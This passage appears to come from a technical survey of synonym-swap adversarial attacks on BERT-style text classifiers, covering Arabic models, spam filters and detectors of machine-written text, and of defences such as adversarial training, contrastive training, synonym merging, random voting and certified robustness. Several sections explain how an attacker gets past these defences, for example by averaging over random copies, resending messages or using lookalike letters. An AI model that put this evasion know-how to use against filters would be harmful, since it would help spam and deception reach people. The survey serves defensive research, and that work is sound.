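Some labels depend on the choice of words itself. Howe and colleagues included an extreme case called WordLength, in which the classifier must decide whether the first word is longer than the second. "Present" is longer than "winner" but "gift" is shorter, so the classifier should change its answer when "gift" replaces "present".

This problem also affects detectors of machine-written text, though less severely. If a language model writes "utilise" where most people would write "use", the choice hardly changes the meaning, but it is evidence of who wrote the text. An encoder that gave both words the same vector would prevent a swap between them from affecting the detector, but it would also remove that evidence.

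A detector can use other signs, such as sentence structure, and an encoder can preserve stylistic differences for the head to use. But the detector then has to use word choice and still classify texts correctly after deliberate word swaps. The ModernBERT detector described earlier missed nearly half of the machine-written texts under a mixture of word-level attacks.

Contextual embeddings are better suited to spam detection. "Claim your free prize" and "claim your free award" are the same offer, so a filter doesn't need to distinguish "prize" from "award". It can still learn to depend on word choice if its training data contains only a few standard phrases.

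### Arabic classifiers

Most of the evidence comes from English, where a word has relatively few forms. Arabic words can carry tense, number and gender in their prefixes and endings, and dialects differ from the standard written language. An Arabic classifier therefore has to handle more variation in wording, and an attacker's replacement word can be ungrammatical in more ways.

In *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024), Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues attacked three classifiers on two Arabic data sets. HARD contains hotel reviews labelled with one of four ratings, and MSDA contains social media posts labelled positive, neutral or negative. The attack ranked words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does, and took replacements from AraBERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on Arabic. It then checked the replacements for part of speech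 and sentence similarity.

| Data set | CNN | LSTM | AraBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARD | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| MSDA | 30% | 25% | 26% |

In a test on 1,000 texts, the attack changed AraBERT's predictions about as often as those of the older networks, which used static GloVe vectors. AraBERT was more accurate on unaltered texts, with 83% on HARD and 86% on MSDA, compared with 80% and 83% for the LSTM.

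Alshahrani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that BERT was more vulnerable, because its "accuracy" on MSDA fell by 26.9 points while that of the other two models fell by about 6. They measure accuracy as the average prediction score, not the share of correct labels. AraBERT started at 90.6% and the LSTM at only 47.5%, so AraBERT's score had much further to fall. The drop is a better measure of lost confidence than of how many labels changed.

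They also report that examples made on other models transferred especially well to AraBERT, but those figures look unreliable. In all twelve comparisons, accuracy on the original texts and accuracy on the attacked texts add up to 100%, apart from rounding. That would happen only if the model classified exactly one version of every text correctly, or if the totals balanced by coincidence each time. They may have calculated the second figure by subtracting the first from 100%.

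Human raters gave the attacked hotel reviews high scores for similarity of meaning, about 4.4 out of 5. But some of the published examples change the correct label, so the classifier's new prediction is hardly a mistake. One replaces "Good" with "Excellent" at the start of a review, and the classifier changes its rating from good to excellent. Another, from MSDA, changes a prayer for mercy on someone called Nadine into a prayer for her protection, which sounds less like condolence.

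Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, tested five BERT-style models on positive and negative tweets. Three were built for Arabic, and the other two, mBERT and XLM-T, cover many languages. One attack replaced the most influential words with suggestions from AraBERT. The other replaced connecting words with similar ones, for example one Arabic word for "who" with another. The table shows accuracy before and after each attack.

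| Model | No attack | AraBERT's suggestions | Connecting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 81% | 36% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 60% | 97.5% |
| CAMeLBERT | 95% | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| mBERT | 87% | 47.8% | 83% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 50% | 55% |

AraBERT was the most robust model against substitute words that AraBERT itself generated, and the least robust when connecting words were changed. The first result resembles the English finding that BERT resists BAE-R, which uses substitutes generated by BERT, better than it resists TextFooler.

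AraBERT lost 58 points when connecting words were replaced, which is surprising because these words carry little sentiment. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that the changes disrupt how the model relates parts of the sentence. But MARBERT lost only 1.5 points to the same kind of attack. It was trained on dialectal text as well as standard Arabic, including tweets, so its training data may have covered more of the variation in the test data.

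The losses under AraBERT's suggestions need more caution because, for four of the five models, the edits amounted to more than 60% of the text by the researchers' measure. Many of the rewrites therefore probably changed more than a few synonyms. The study also included no static-embedding or word-counting classifier, so it can't show whether context gives Arabic models an advantage.

The difference between blind and guided substitutions also seems to hold for Arabic BERT models. Alajmi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which replacing words without regard to their importance lowered AraBERT's accuracy by 7% and CAMeLBERT's by 10%. Substitutions guided by gradients lowered them by 37% and 36%, respectively.

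## Training the encoder to ignore synonym swaps

Fine-tuning on spam labels doesn't teach a model to treat "prize" and "award" alike, and it can push their vectors apart. To correct this, developers can add swapped texts to the training data with their original labels, train the encoder to give a text and its swapped version similar output vectors, or bring the input vectors of synonyms together before the encoder processes them.

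### Adversarial training with a cheaper attack

Adversarial training attacks the training texts and then teaches the model to label the results correctly. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, minimise the average over the training set of

loss(x, y) + α × loss(x′, y)

where x is a text, y is its label, x′ is the attacked version and α is a weight, which they set to 1. In the earlier TextFooler example, the filter gave the original message a 0.96 probability of being spam and the final rewrite 0.47. The usual loss is −log of the probability of the correct label, so the two terms are 0.04 and 0.76, and the rewrite has far more influence on the next change to the weights.

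The main obstacle is time. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, so attacking 20,000 training reviews once would take about four days. Yoo and Qi designed A2T, the gradient-based attack in Singh's comparison, to be fast enough for training. It gets the importance of every word from one forward and one backward run of the model, instead of one run per word:

I(w) = ‖∂loss / ∂e(w)‖₁

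where e(w) is the word's input vector and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute values. Changing only the ranking method cut TextFooler's time to 8,760 seconds. A2T also uses a small DistilBERT model to check sentence similarity, and it took 5,988 seconds, about a third of the original time.

Training begins with one ordinary pass through the data. Before each of three further passes, the program shuffles the training texts and attacks them until the number of successful rewrites reaches 20% of the size of the training set. It then trains the model on the originals and the rewrites together. Using more rewrites didn't make the model more robust on IMDB.

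The table shows attack success rates, in percent, before and after A2T training. PSO is a population-based search that takes its synonyms from HowNet, a lexical database.

| Attack | Encoder | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | BERT | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| | RoBERTa | 34.3 → 12.4 | 18.6 → 12.1 | 19.9 → 7.6 | 48.4 → 8.3 |
| TextFooler | BERT | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
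| | RoBERTa | 95.2 → 82.4 | 94.4 → 91.0 | 74.5 → 68.7 | 96.7 → 91.4 |
| PWWS | BERT | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| | RoBERTa | 96.6 → 84.4 | 83.8 → 81.9 | 77.9 → 73.1 | 98.2 → 97.1 |
| BAE | BERT | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| | RoBERTa | 65.5 → 56.8 | 56.4 → 54.7 | 44.4 → 38.0 | 75.6 → 76.0 |
| PSO | BERT | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |
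| | RoBERTa | 34.8 → 12.9 | 88.0 → 81.6 | 35.7 → 21.6 | 90.6 → 85.3 |

Training cut A2T's success rate by 35% to 83%. The success rates of the other attacks fell much less, except for PSO on the longer reviews, and on MR and SNLI most of these attacks succeeded nearly as often as before. A2T sets strict limits on similarity, so training left out many of the swaps that TextFooler and PWWS can use. Human raters rejected most of those swaps, so the gain against A2T may show how well the model handles real synonyms better than the gain against TextFooler does. But strict limits also favour changed word endings over synonyms, which makes the A2T figures hard to interpret too.

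A developer who tests this kind of training on old attacks can easily overestimate how well it works. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 TextFooler rewrites of IMDB reviews that had fooled the ordinary BERT, and the A2T-trained BERT classified 94% of them correctly. But when TextFooler queried the trained model directly, it succeeded 66% of the time.

Clean accuracy hardly changed. BERT gained 0.2 to 0.5 points on the three review data sets and lost 0.1 on SNLI. It sometimes did worse on data from another source. For example, the version trained on MR fell from 90.6% to 88.5% on Yelp reviews.

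The choice of replacement words had a larger effect on clean accuracy. Yoo and Qi also trained models on a variant of A2T that uses BERT's masked-word predictions instead of counter-fitted neighbours. This lowered BERT's clean accuracy on all four data sets, by as much as 2.4 points on SNLI. They suggest that the predicted words often change the meaning. If training replaces "delicious" with "awful" and keeps the positive label, it teaches the model to ignore a difference that should change the label.

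Adversarial training specifies only which label a rewritten text should get, but in Yoo and Qi's experiments it also made the encoder's vectors more stable. For all six attacks they tried, BERT's CLS vectors for a text and its attacked version were closer together after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

### Contrastive training on the output vector

Contrastive training asks for this closeness directly and doesn't need labels. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, added a contrastive stage between BERT's pre-training and its fine-tuning. For a text with vector z and a swapped version with vector z′, the loss is

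−log [ exp(z · z′ / τ) / Σₖ exp(z · zₖ / τ) ]

The sum runs over the swapped version and a large set of other texts, and the constant τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss has the same form as the remembering term in RIFT, but it does not use a frozen copy of pre-trained BERT.

Suppose the original text's scaled similarity is 3 with its swapped version, and 1 and 0 with two other texts. The fraction is then 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If a more damaging swap lowers the first similarity to 1, the fraction falls to 0.42 and the loss rises to 0.86. Training can reduce the loss by pulling the swapped version closer to the original or by pushing the other texts away.

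The program works much like the earlier attack on T5, OPT and Llama, but it chooses the replacement that moves z furthest in the direction that increases the contrastive loss. Pre-trained BERT generates up to 25 replacements for each word, and the program discards any whose counter-fitted vector has a cosine similarity below 0.5 with the original word's vector. It swaps up to 10 words, or 15 on IMDB, and changes no more than a fifth of the text.

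Meng and colleagues call this the Geometry Attack. It took 0.44 seconds per AG News article, compared with 2.48 for TextFooler, but they still used eight graphics processors. They kept a queue of tens of thousands of vectors from earlier batches to have enough other texts for comparison.

A small extra network computes the vector z from the CLS vector. The developers discard that network before fine-tuning, so the classifier doesn't use z. This is meant to keep the contrastive loss from removing information the classifier needs. The loss treats every other text as different, so it would push the vectors of two spam messages apart even if the messages made the same offer.

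Meng and colleagues also tried a milder version that translates a text into another language and back instead of swapping words. The table gives TextFooler's success rate against each model. "Both" means contrastive training with word swaps followed by adversarial training.

| Data set | Ordinary fine-tuning | Contrastive, translation | Contrastive, word swaps | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
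| AG News | 87.6% | 84.6% | 80.7% | 25.1% | 23.5% |
| Yelp | 94.3% | 91.6% | 88.2% | 52.4% | 50.1% |
| IMDB | 99.0% | 96.6% | 87.8% | 75.3% | 74.4% |
| DBpedia | 79.3% | 76.8% | 74.5% | 16.5% | 14.8% |

Contrastive training with word swaps lowered the attack success rate by 5 to 11 points and kept clean accuracy within 0.1 points of the ordinary model's. Adversarial training, which attacks the classifier while it learns the labels, lowered the success rate by 24 to 63 points and clean accuracy by up to 0.9 points. Adding the contrastive stage to adversarial training lowered the success rate by only one or two more points.

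The contrastive stage could still help a developer who has many unlabelled messages. It works best when those messages resemble the texts the classifier will see. When Meng and colleagues ran it on DBpedia encyclopedia entries and then fine-tuned the model on IMDB film reviews, TextFooler's attacks succeeded 95.7% of the time, compared with 87.8% when the contrastive stage also used the IMDB reviews.

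Adversarial training worked much better against TextFooler on Yelp in Meng and colleagues' study than in Yoo and Qi's, where it did not help. One possible reason is that Meng and colleagues made new rewrites for every batch of training texts, so the attack always targeted the current model. On AG News, TextFooler still fooled a model trained on rewrites made once in advance 59.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on rewrites made during training. Another possible reason is that the Geometry Attack allows looser word substitutions than A2T, closer to those that TextFooler uses.

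The table shows how far successful attacks moved the vectors. It compares the average distance from a text to its attacked version with the average distance to other texts and their attacked versions.

| Data set | Distance to | Ordinary | Contrastive | Adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Attacked version | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| | Other texts | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Yelp | Attacked version | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
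| | Other texts | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

On Yelp, ordinary BERT embedded an attacked review almost as far from its original as from a different review. Comparisons with ordinary BERT favour the models trained to resist swaps, because the swaps were chosen to fool ordinary BERT. Adversarial training brought attacked reviews closer to their originals than the loss designed for that purpose did.

### Merging synonyms at the input

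Both methods so far have to search a huge number of combinations of swaps, although each word has only a few synonyms. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, therefore work on BERT's table of input vectors, one word at a time. For a word w, their triplet loss is

L(w) = average d(w, s) − average min(d(w, r), c) + c

The first average is over the synonyms s of the word w, the second is over words r picked at random from the dictionary, and d is the distance between two input vectors. The constant c limits how far training pushes random words away. The full objective adds the average of L(w) over the words in a text to the ordinary classification loss. Yang and colleagues call the method Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML).

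They set c for BERT to 70% of the average distance between its word vectors, or about 1.04. Suppose "prize" is 0.9 from "award" and 1.1 from "trophy", and the random words "Tuesday" and "river" are 1.5 and 0.8 away. "Tuesday" counts as 1.04 because of the limit, so

L = 1.0 − (1.04 + 0.8) / 2 + 1.04 = 1.12

The triplet loss reaches its minimum of 0 only when the synonyms have the same vector as "prize" and the random words are at least 1.04 away. It therefore keeps pulling synonyms together until their vectors are identical, and only the classification loss can counteract this.

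BERT splits some words into pieces, which complicates the training because a split word has no single input vector. Yang and colleagues nearly doubled the vocabulary by adding whole words until it covered the 50,000 most frequent words in the data set. Each new word's vector started as the average of its pieces' vectors. Accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack was 81.2% with this vocabulary but 64.7% when only 30,000 words were covered, which suggests that rare synonyms split into pieces are a large part of the problem.

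The next table compares ordinary training with FTML on BERT and on two networks that start from static GloVe vectors. Yelp-5 has five classes, one for each star rating, and Yahoo! Answers has ten topic classes for questions and answers.

| Data set | Network | Clean: ordinary | Clean: FTML | PWWS: ordinary | PWWS: FTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | 89.7% | 88.1% | 0.6% | 81.1% |
| | LSTM | 89.1% | 87.2% | 0.2% | 79.0% |
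| | BERT | 92.4% | 91.3% | 16.6% | 81.2% |
| Yelp-5 | CNN | 62.7% | 59.9% | 1.1% | 56.7% |
| | LSTM | 64.8% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 57.5% |
| | BERT | 65.7% | 63.0% | 2.4% | 55.4% |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 72.6% | 69.4% | 6.8% | 65.1% |
| | LSTM | 74.7% | 71.4% | 12.2% | 67.8% |
| | BERT | 77.0% | 74.8% | 20.7% | 70.0% |

The gains in accuracy under attack are very large, but BERT lost 1.1 to 2.7 points of clean accuracy. Context also adds little protection once the encoder is trained this way. BERT and the CNN had almost the same accuracy under attack on IMDB, and BERT did worse than both older networks on Yelp-5.

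The vectors can also help defend networks other than the one that produced them. An LSTM with frozen vectors from the CNN and no other defence kept 80.2% accuracy under PWWS on IMDB. The method adds little training time. One pass through IMDB took 12 minutes with BERT, compared with 11 for ordinary fine-tuning and 100 for ASCC, which trains the model on the most damaging weighted mixture of each word's synonyms.

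### What merging can destroy

A word with several meanings can link words that have little in common. "Complimentary" can mean "free" or "flattering". If training pulls "complimentary" close to both words, they also end up close to each other, because the distance between them can't exceed the sum of their distances to "complimentary".

The random words in the triplet loss are meant to prevent such chains from collapsing. When Yang and colleagues set c to 0, so that the loss only pulled synonyms together, the CNN's clean accuracy was lower than with any other value they tried. With the normal setting, the average distance from "substantial" was 0.0004 to one group of its synonyms, 3.85 to a second group and 6.69 to unrelated words. The method preserved some distance between senses but made "substantial" practically indistinguishable from the first group.

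Merging synonyms at the input is harmless if they always support the same label. It could harm a star-rating classifier if "good" and "excellent" merged, or a detector of machine-written text that relies on word choice. After the merge, the neighbouring words are the encoder's only evidence of which word was used. A loss on the output vector is less restrictive, because the encoder still receives different inputs and can preserve a difference where the labels require it.

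BERT lost 2.7 points of clean accuracy on the five star ratings and 1.1 on IMDB's two labels, as one would expect if merging makes degrees of praise harder to distinguish. But it also lost 2.2 points on topics, so something else may explain part of the loss.

The triplet loss does not treat antonyms specially. It pushes "prize" away from random words, few of which will be antonyms. The main protection against merging a word with its antonym is the synonym list, which Yang and colleagues took from counter-fitted vectors. If an antonym got into that list, the method would merge it with its opposite.

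### Defences under the same attack rules

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT with many defences under the same rules. An attack could change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, choose from at most 50 candidates per word, and make at most 50 queries per word of text. The altered text also had to keep a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original. Defences that needed a synonym list took it from plain GloVe vectors, while the attackers used counter-fitted vectors.

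The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the training methods.

| Training | AG News: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Attacked texts added | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
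| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

The simplest form of adversarial training adds attacked texts to the training data. This doubled accuracy under TextFooler on AG News but barely improved it under BERT-Attack on IMDB.

FreeLB doesn't swap words at all. It moves their input vectors X by a small amount δ in the most damaging direction and trains the model on the result:

minimise, over the weights, the maximum of loss(X + δ, y) for ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

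The search for δ takes several steps of fixed length. Li and colleagues removed the limit ε, increased the number of steps, and called the result FreeLB++. The vectors can move by at most t × a in t steps of length a, so more steps let training cover a larger region around each text. On AG News, accuracy under attack was highest at 30 steps and then fell, perhaps because the shifted vectors no longer resembled the original text.

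FreeLB++ has the highest accuracy in every column of the table except BERT-Attack on AG News, and it needs no synonym list. The method makes the model less sensitive to any damaging shift in a word's embedding, which could include a shift toward an antonym, but clean accuracy rose slightly on both data sets.

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. ASCC kept 39.0% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News with the attacker's list, compared with 28.2% with its own. For DNE, a related method that also trains on mixtures of synonym vectors, the figures were 44.9% and 28.7%. Ordinary BERT kept 19.1%, so more than half of each method's gain depended on knowing the attacker's list, even though the two lists overlapped considerably.

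FTML wasn't in this comparison, but the result affects how to read its scores. Yang and colleagues defined a word's synonyms as the eight nearest words within a fixed distance, and used that definition for both the defence and the attacks. Their 81% on IMDB was therefore measured against attacks limited to the defender's list of synonyms, while a spammer can take words from any thesaurus.

### Protection against other manipulations

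If synonym swaps stop working, a spammer can try another kind of edit. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested how far training against one manipulation protects against others. They studied models that score texts, including a search model built on base BERT that scores passages by relevance to a query.

In two of the attacks, a program edited an irrelevant passage until it ranked first. One made simple edits, such as typos and deleted or duplicated words, and the other used replacements proposed by a masked language model. A third attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeded if the passage's score rose. The table gives the average number of edits needed, the success rate of the inserted sentences, and the model's search quality on unmodified text, where higher is better.

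| Training against | Edits needed: simple | Edits needed: word swaps | Inserted sentence succeeds | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.7 | 33.9 | 31.2% | 57.0 |
| Simple edits | 161 | 38.5 | 29.5% | 57.4 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 66.4 | 35.2 | 30.2% | 56.8 |
| Shifted input vectors | 80.2 | 36.2 | 28.2% | 58.1 |
| Inserted text | 63.8 | 33.9 | 10.2% | 57.0 |
| Paraphrases | 62.0 | 34.1 | 29.6% | 57.3 |
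| All except paraphrases | 163 | 44.0 | 10.4% | 57.7 |

Training helped mainly against the type of manipulation it used. After training on simple edits, attacks of that kind required 2.6 times as many edits, but word-swap attacks required only 14% more. Training the model to score paraphrases alike made almost no difference to word swaps, which agrees with the small gain from translated texts in Meng's study. An average paraphrase doesn't contain the particular words an attacker would look for.

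Combining the training methods worked best against word swaps, but the attack still succeeded every time. The attack could make up to 512 edits and didn't have to preserve the passage's meaning, so this result isn't a fair estimate of what synonyms can do. How much training against one kind of attack helped against another also varied between models. In a Llama model that scores chatbot answers, training on inserted text alone raised the number of word swaps needed for a successful attack from 48.6 to 73.5. The combined training lowered that model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons from 63.3% to 62.9%.

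Spam filters show a similar limit. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* retrained its own filters on attacked messages and withheld some attacks from training. Protection carried over almost completely to withheld attacks of the same family, but much less to changes in character encoding, such as lookalike letters. A filter trained to ignore synonym swaps may therefore still miss "prize" written with a Cyrillic letter.

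The transfer within a family may be weaker against a spammer who adapts. The researchers made the additional training messages from a tenth of the spam in their test set, so the retrained filters may have been trained on altered versions of messages they later had to classify. The researchers also tested the filters on old attacked messages, which A2T-trained BERT resisted far better than new ones.

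## Voting, detection and proofs at prediction time

Developers can also protect a classifier while it is in use. They can have it label several randomly reworded copies of a message and combine the labels by vote, so that the result depends less on any single word. Under certain conditions, they can also use the votes to prove that no swap from a given list could change the label. A separate detector can look for words an attacker may have put in.

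### Voting over reworded copies

Hauser and colleagues, whose human judges rejected most of the successful attacks, also built a two-step defence that starts with data augmentation. During fine-tuning, a program uses gradients to find the most important 40% of the words in each text and ignores any stop words among them. It replaces each of the other important words with one whose counter-fitted vector has a similarity above 0.5. Because attacks tend to use less similar words, it chooses each candidate with a probability proportional to 1 − similarity, so a candidate with a similarity of 0.6 is twice as likely as one with 0.8. BERT trains on both the original and altered texts, with the same labels.

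The second step is a vote. The program makes eight copies of the input text and replaces a random 40% of the eligible words in each with random candidates from the same set. It adds up BERT's scores for each label over the copies and chooses the label with the highest total.

Suppose an attacked spam message has a margin of −0.1, so the filter would deliver it. The eight copies have margins of 1.4, −0.3, 0.8, 2.1, −0.5, 0.6, 1.0 and −0.1. Three copies still look legitimate, but the margins add up to 5.0, so the filter blocks the message.

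The last three columns of the table show attack success rates. Both PWWS and BERT-Attack had to keep word similarity at or above 0.5.

| Data set | Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | None | 94.6% | 85.0% | 16.4% | 20.7% |
| | Augmentation | 94.8% | 52.4% | 10.7% | 18.6% |
| | Voting | 87.9% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| | Both | 93.8% | 3.9% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
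| Yelp | None | 97.3% | 90.5% | 33.3% | 49.5% |
| | Augmentation | 97.1% | 29.8% | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| | Voting | 94.5% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| | Both | 96.6% | 4.4% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

Voting provided most of the protection against TextFooler on AG News, but it lowered an ordinary BERT's clean accuracy by almost seven points. The copies used for voting contain many odd words, and BERT had not learned to classify such texts. After augmentation, voting lowered clean accuracy by only one point.

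Augmentation is also much faster than adversarial training. On AG News it took five and a half hours, while training on freshly attacked texts took 160 hours but lowered TextFooler's success rate further, to 34.5%. Using more copies in the vote helped little. Four copies reversed 92.1% of TextFooler's remaining successes on AG News, and 32 reversed 93.0%.

The defence had an advantage that a spam filter wouldn't have. Hauser and colleagues always matched the defence's similarity limit to the attack's and used the same counter-fitted vectors as TextFooler, so BERT trained on much the same candidate substitutes that the attacker later used.

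### An attacker who knows about the vote

A more serious problem is that Hauser and colleagues did not run the attack against the classifier with voting in place. They used TextFooler to find rewrites that fooled a single run of BERT, then applied the vote to those rewrites. They acknowledge that a real attacker would query the whole system, including the vote, and leave that test to future work. The 3.9% is therefore closer to a transfer result than to a success rate against the defended classifier. The two can differ widely, as they did for Yoo and Qi's A2T-trained BERT.

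Rewrites made to fool a single run of the classifier are easy to undo because TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes. If a rewrite needs three swaps to work and each copy replaces 40% of the words, all three survive in only 0.6³ ≈ 22% of the copies. An attacker who knew about the vote could keep swapping words until most copies had the wrong label.

Hauser and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because random copies make the scores noisy and the attacker can't easily tell which words matter. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) uses the same principle but adds randomness to the model's internal vectors instead of the words.

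The attacker can reduce the noise by averaging. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) adapts TextFooler and BERT-Attack to a defence that randomly substitutes synonyms. For each candidate rewrite x, the adapted attack makes k random copies tᵢ(x) and uses their average score:

(1/k) Σ f(tᵢ(x))

Suppose a swap lowers the average score by 0.05, and the scores of individual copies have a standard deviation of 0.2. An attacker learns little about the swap from one query. Averaging over 64 copies reduces the standard deviation of the average to 0.2 / √64 = 0.025, half the size of the effect, but the attack then needs 64 times as many queries.

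The adapted attacks lowered accuracy only slightly more than the original ones on the four data sets in that study. This is the best evidence here that random voting can withstand an attacker who prepares for it, but the study tested a different defence from Hauser's, and an attacker who averages over more copies might do better.

Noise protects less well against rewrites that a spammer finds by attacking a substitute classifier with no random step. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* excludes such attacks because they require knowing the target's architecture, but a spammer may guess the architecture correctly.

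Random voting also gives the spammer several chances with the same text. If a rewritten message has a 10% chance of passing each vote, sending it 20 times gives an 88% chance that at least one copy gets through, unless the filter recognises the repeats.

### A certificate from random replacement

Testing a defence against known attacks can't rule out that a better attack would succeed. Certified robustness is a proof that no allowed combination of word swaps changes the label a classifier gives a particular text. There are too many combinations to check each one, but random voting makes this unnecessary.

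*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives each word a synonym set, which contains the words an attacker may replace it with, and a perturbation set, which the defence uses to make random copies of the text. For each copy, the defence replaces every word with a random member of its perturbation set, which can be the word itself. The final prediction is the label the classifier gives most often over all possible copies.

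The proof uses the overlap between perturbation sets. If "prize" and "award" have nearly the same perturbation set, "claim your prize" and "claim your award" produce nearly the same random copies, and the votes can't differ much. For a word x, let q(x) be the share of its perturbation set that it has in common with the perturbation set of its least favourable synonym. If the attacker may replace every word, then no rewrite can change any label's share of the vote by more than

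q = 1 − q(x₁) × q(x₂) × … × q(x_L)

The attack could lower the winning label's share by q and raise the runner-up's share by q, so the label is safe if

winner's share − runner-up's share > 2q

Take "claim your free prize" and suppose that each perturbation set has 100 words. The overlap is 95 words for "claim", 90 for "free" and 90 for "prize", and "your" has no synonyms, so its overlap is complete. Then

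q = 1 − 0.95 × 1 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.23

and the winner must lead by more than 0.46. The exact shares are unknown, so Ye and colleagues estimate them from 5,000 random copies and allow for sampling error. With two labels and 99% confidence, the allowance is 0.046, which raises the required lead to 0.51.

If the classifier labels 4,600 copies as spam, the lead is 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84 and the message gets a certificate, which means that no combination of the listed synonyms can make the voting filter deliver it. With 3,700 spam votes, the lead is 0.48, and the filter still blocks the message but without a certificate. In that case the method can't rule out a successful attack, though one may not exist.

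The method worked on film reviews with hundreds of words, although long texts should be hard to certify this way. If 14 words each had an overlap of 95%, q would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51, and even a unanimous vote wouldn't be enough. The method probably worked because of how Ye and colleagues chose the perturbation sets. They linked words through chains of synonyms and used the whole linked group if it had no more than K words (usually 100). All the words in such a group have the same perturbation set, so their overlap is complete and swapping them doesn't affect q.

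For these groups, the defence works much like merging synonyms at the input, because the voting classifier can't distinguish the members. Like merging, it has trouble with words that have several meanings. The effect of K on a CNN shows the drawback. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that are both correctly classified and certified.

| K, IMDB | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
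| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Larger sets overlap more, so the gap between clean and certified accuracy shrinks, but the copies also preserve less of the original text.

The method needs only the classifier's labels, so it works with any architecture. With BERT, certified accuracy on IMDB rose to 87.4%. Ye and colleagues used BERT to compute the features and trained only the top layer on the reworded texts, which shows that a strong certificate is possible with a largely frozen encoder. Two-label sentiment was an easy case, however, and the CNN's certified accuracy on five-label Amazon reviews was only 24.9%.

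Ye and colleagues compare their BERT classifier's certified accuracy of 87.4% with the 20.1% accuracy of an ordinary BERT attacked by TextFooler, and conclude that their classifier must keep at least 87.4% under the same attack. This follows only if TextFooler takes its words from their synonym table. They required a similarity of at least 0.8 between synonyms, whereas the versions of TextFooler described earlier accept 0.7 or 0.5. TextFooler may therefore make swaps that the certificate doesn't cover, such as replacing "prize" with "award" if the table doesn't list "award" as a synonym.

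### Masking removes the need for a synonym list

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, argue that defenders can't know an attacker's synonyms in advance. Their method, RanMASK, replaces random words with BERT's mask symbol rather than with synonyms, and takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions for the masked copies. They train the classifier on masked texts so that it can handle the missing words.

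The proof depends on how many words the attacker changes. Suppose a text has h words, each copy keeps k of them, and the attacker changes d. The chance that a copy keeps at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of h. Copies that keep none of the changed words are the same before and after the attack. If p is the correct label's share of the vote on the original text, the label is safe when

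p − βΔ > 0.5

Here β is the share of correct votes among the copies of the original text that keep at least one word the attacker will change.

For a message of ten words with two words left visible and two changed, Δ = 1 − 28/45 = 0.38. If p is 0.9 and β is 1, its highest possible value, the left-hand side is 0.52 and the message gets a certificate. With three changed words, the left-hand side falls to 0.37 and the proof fails. If the copies left five words visible instead of two, the proof would fail even with one changed word.

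Strong certificates therefore require heavy masking. *MaskPure* (2024) reports the following results for RanMASK on AG News. The last column gives the largest number of changed words at which more than half of the texts keep the correct label.

| Words masked | Accuracy | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 |

A typical AG News article has 43 words, so masking 90% leaves about four. Accuracy still stays at 91%, but topics are a favourable case because many words point to the same label. Training on masked texts also seems to matter. When Hauser and colleagues masked 30% of the words without such training, their classifier's accuracy on AG News fell to 76.3%. Masking 90% of a 14-word text message would leave only one word.

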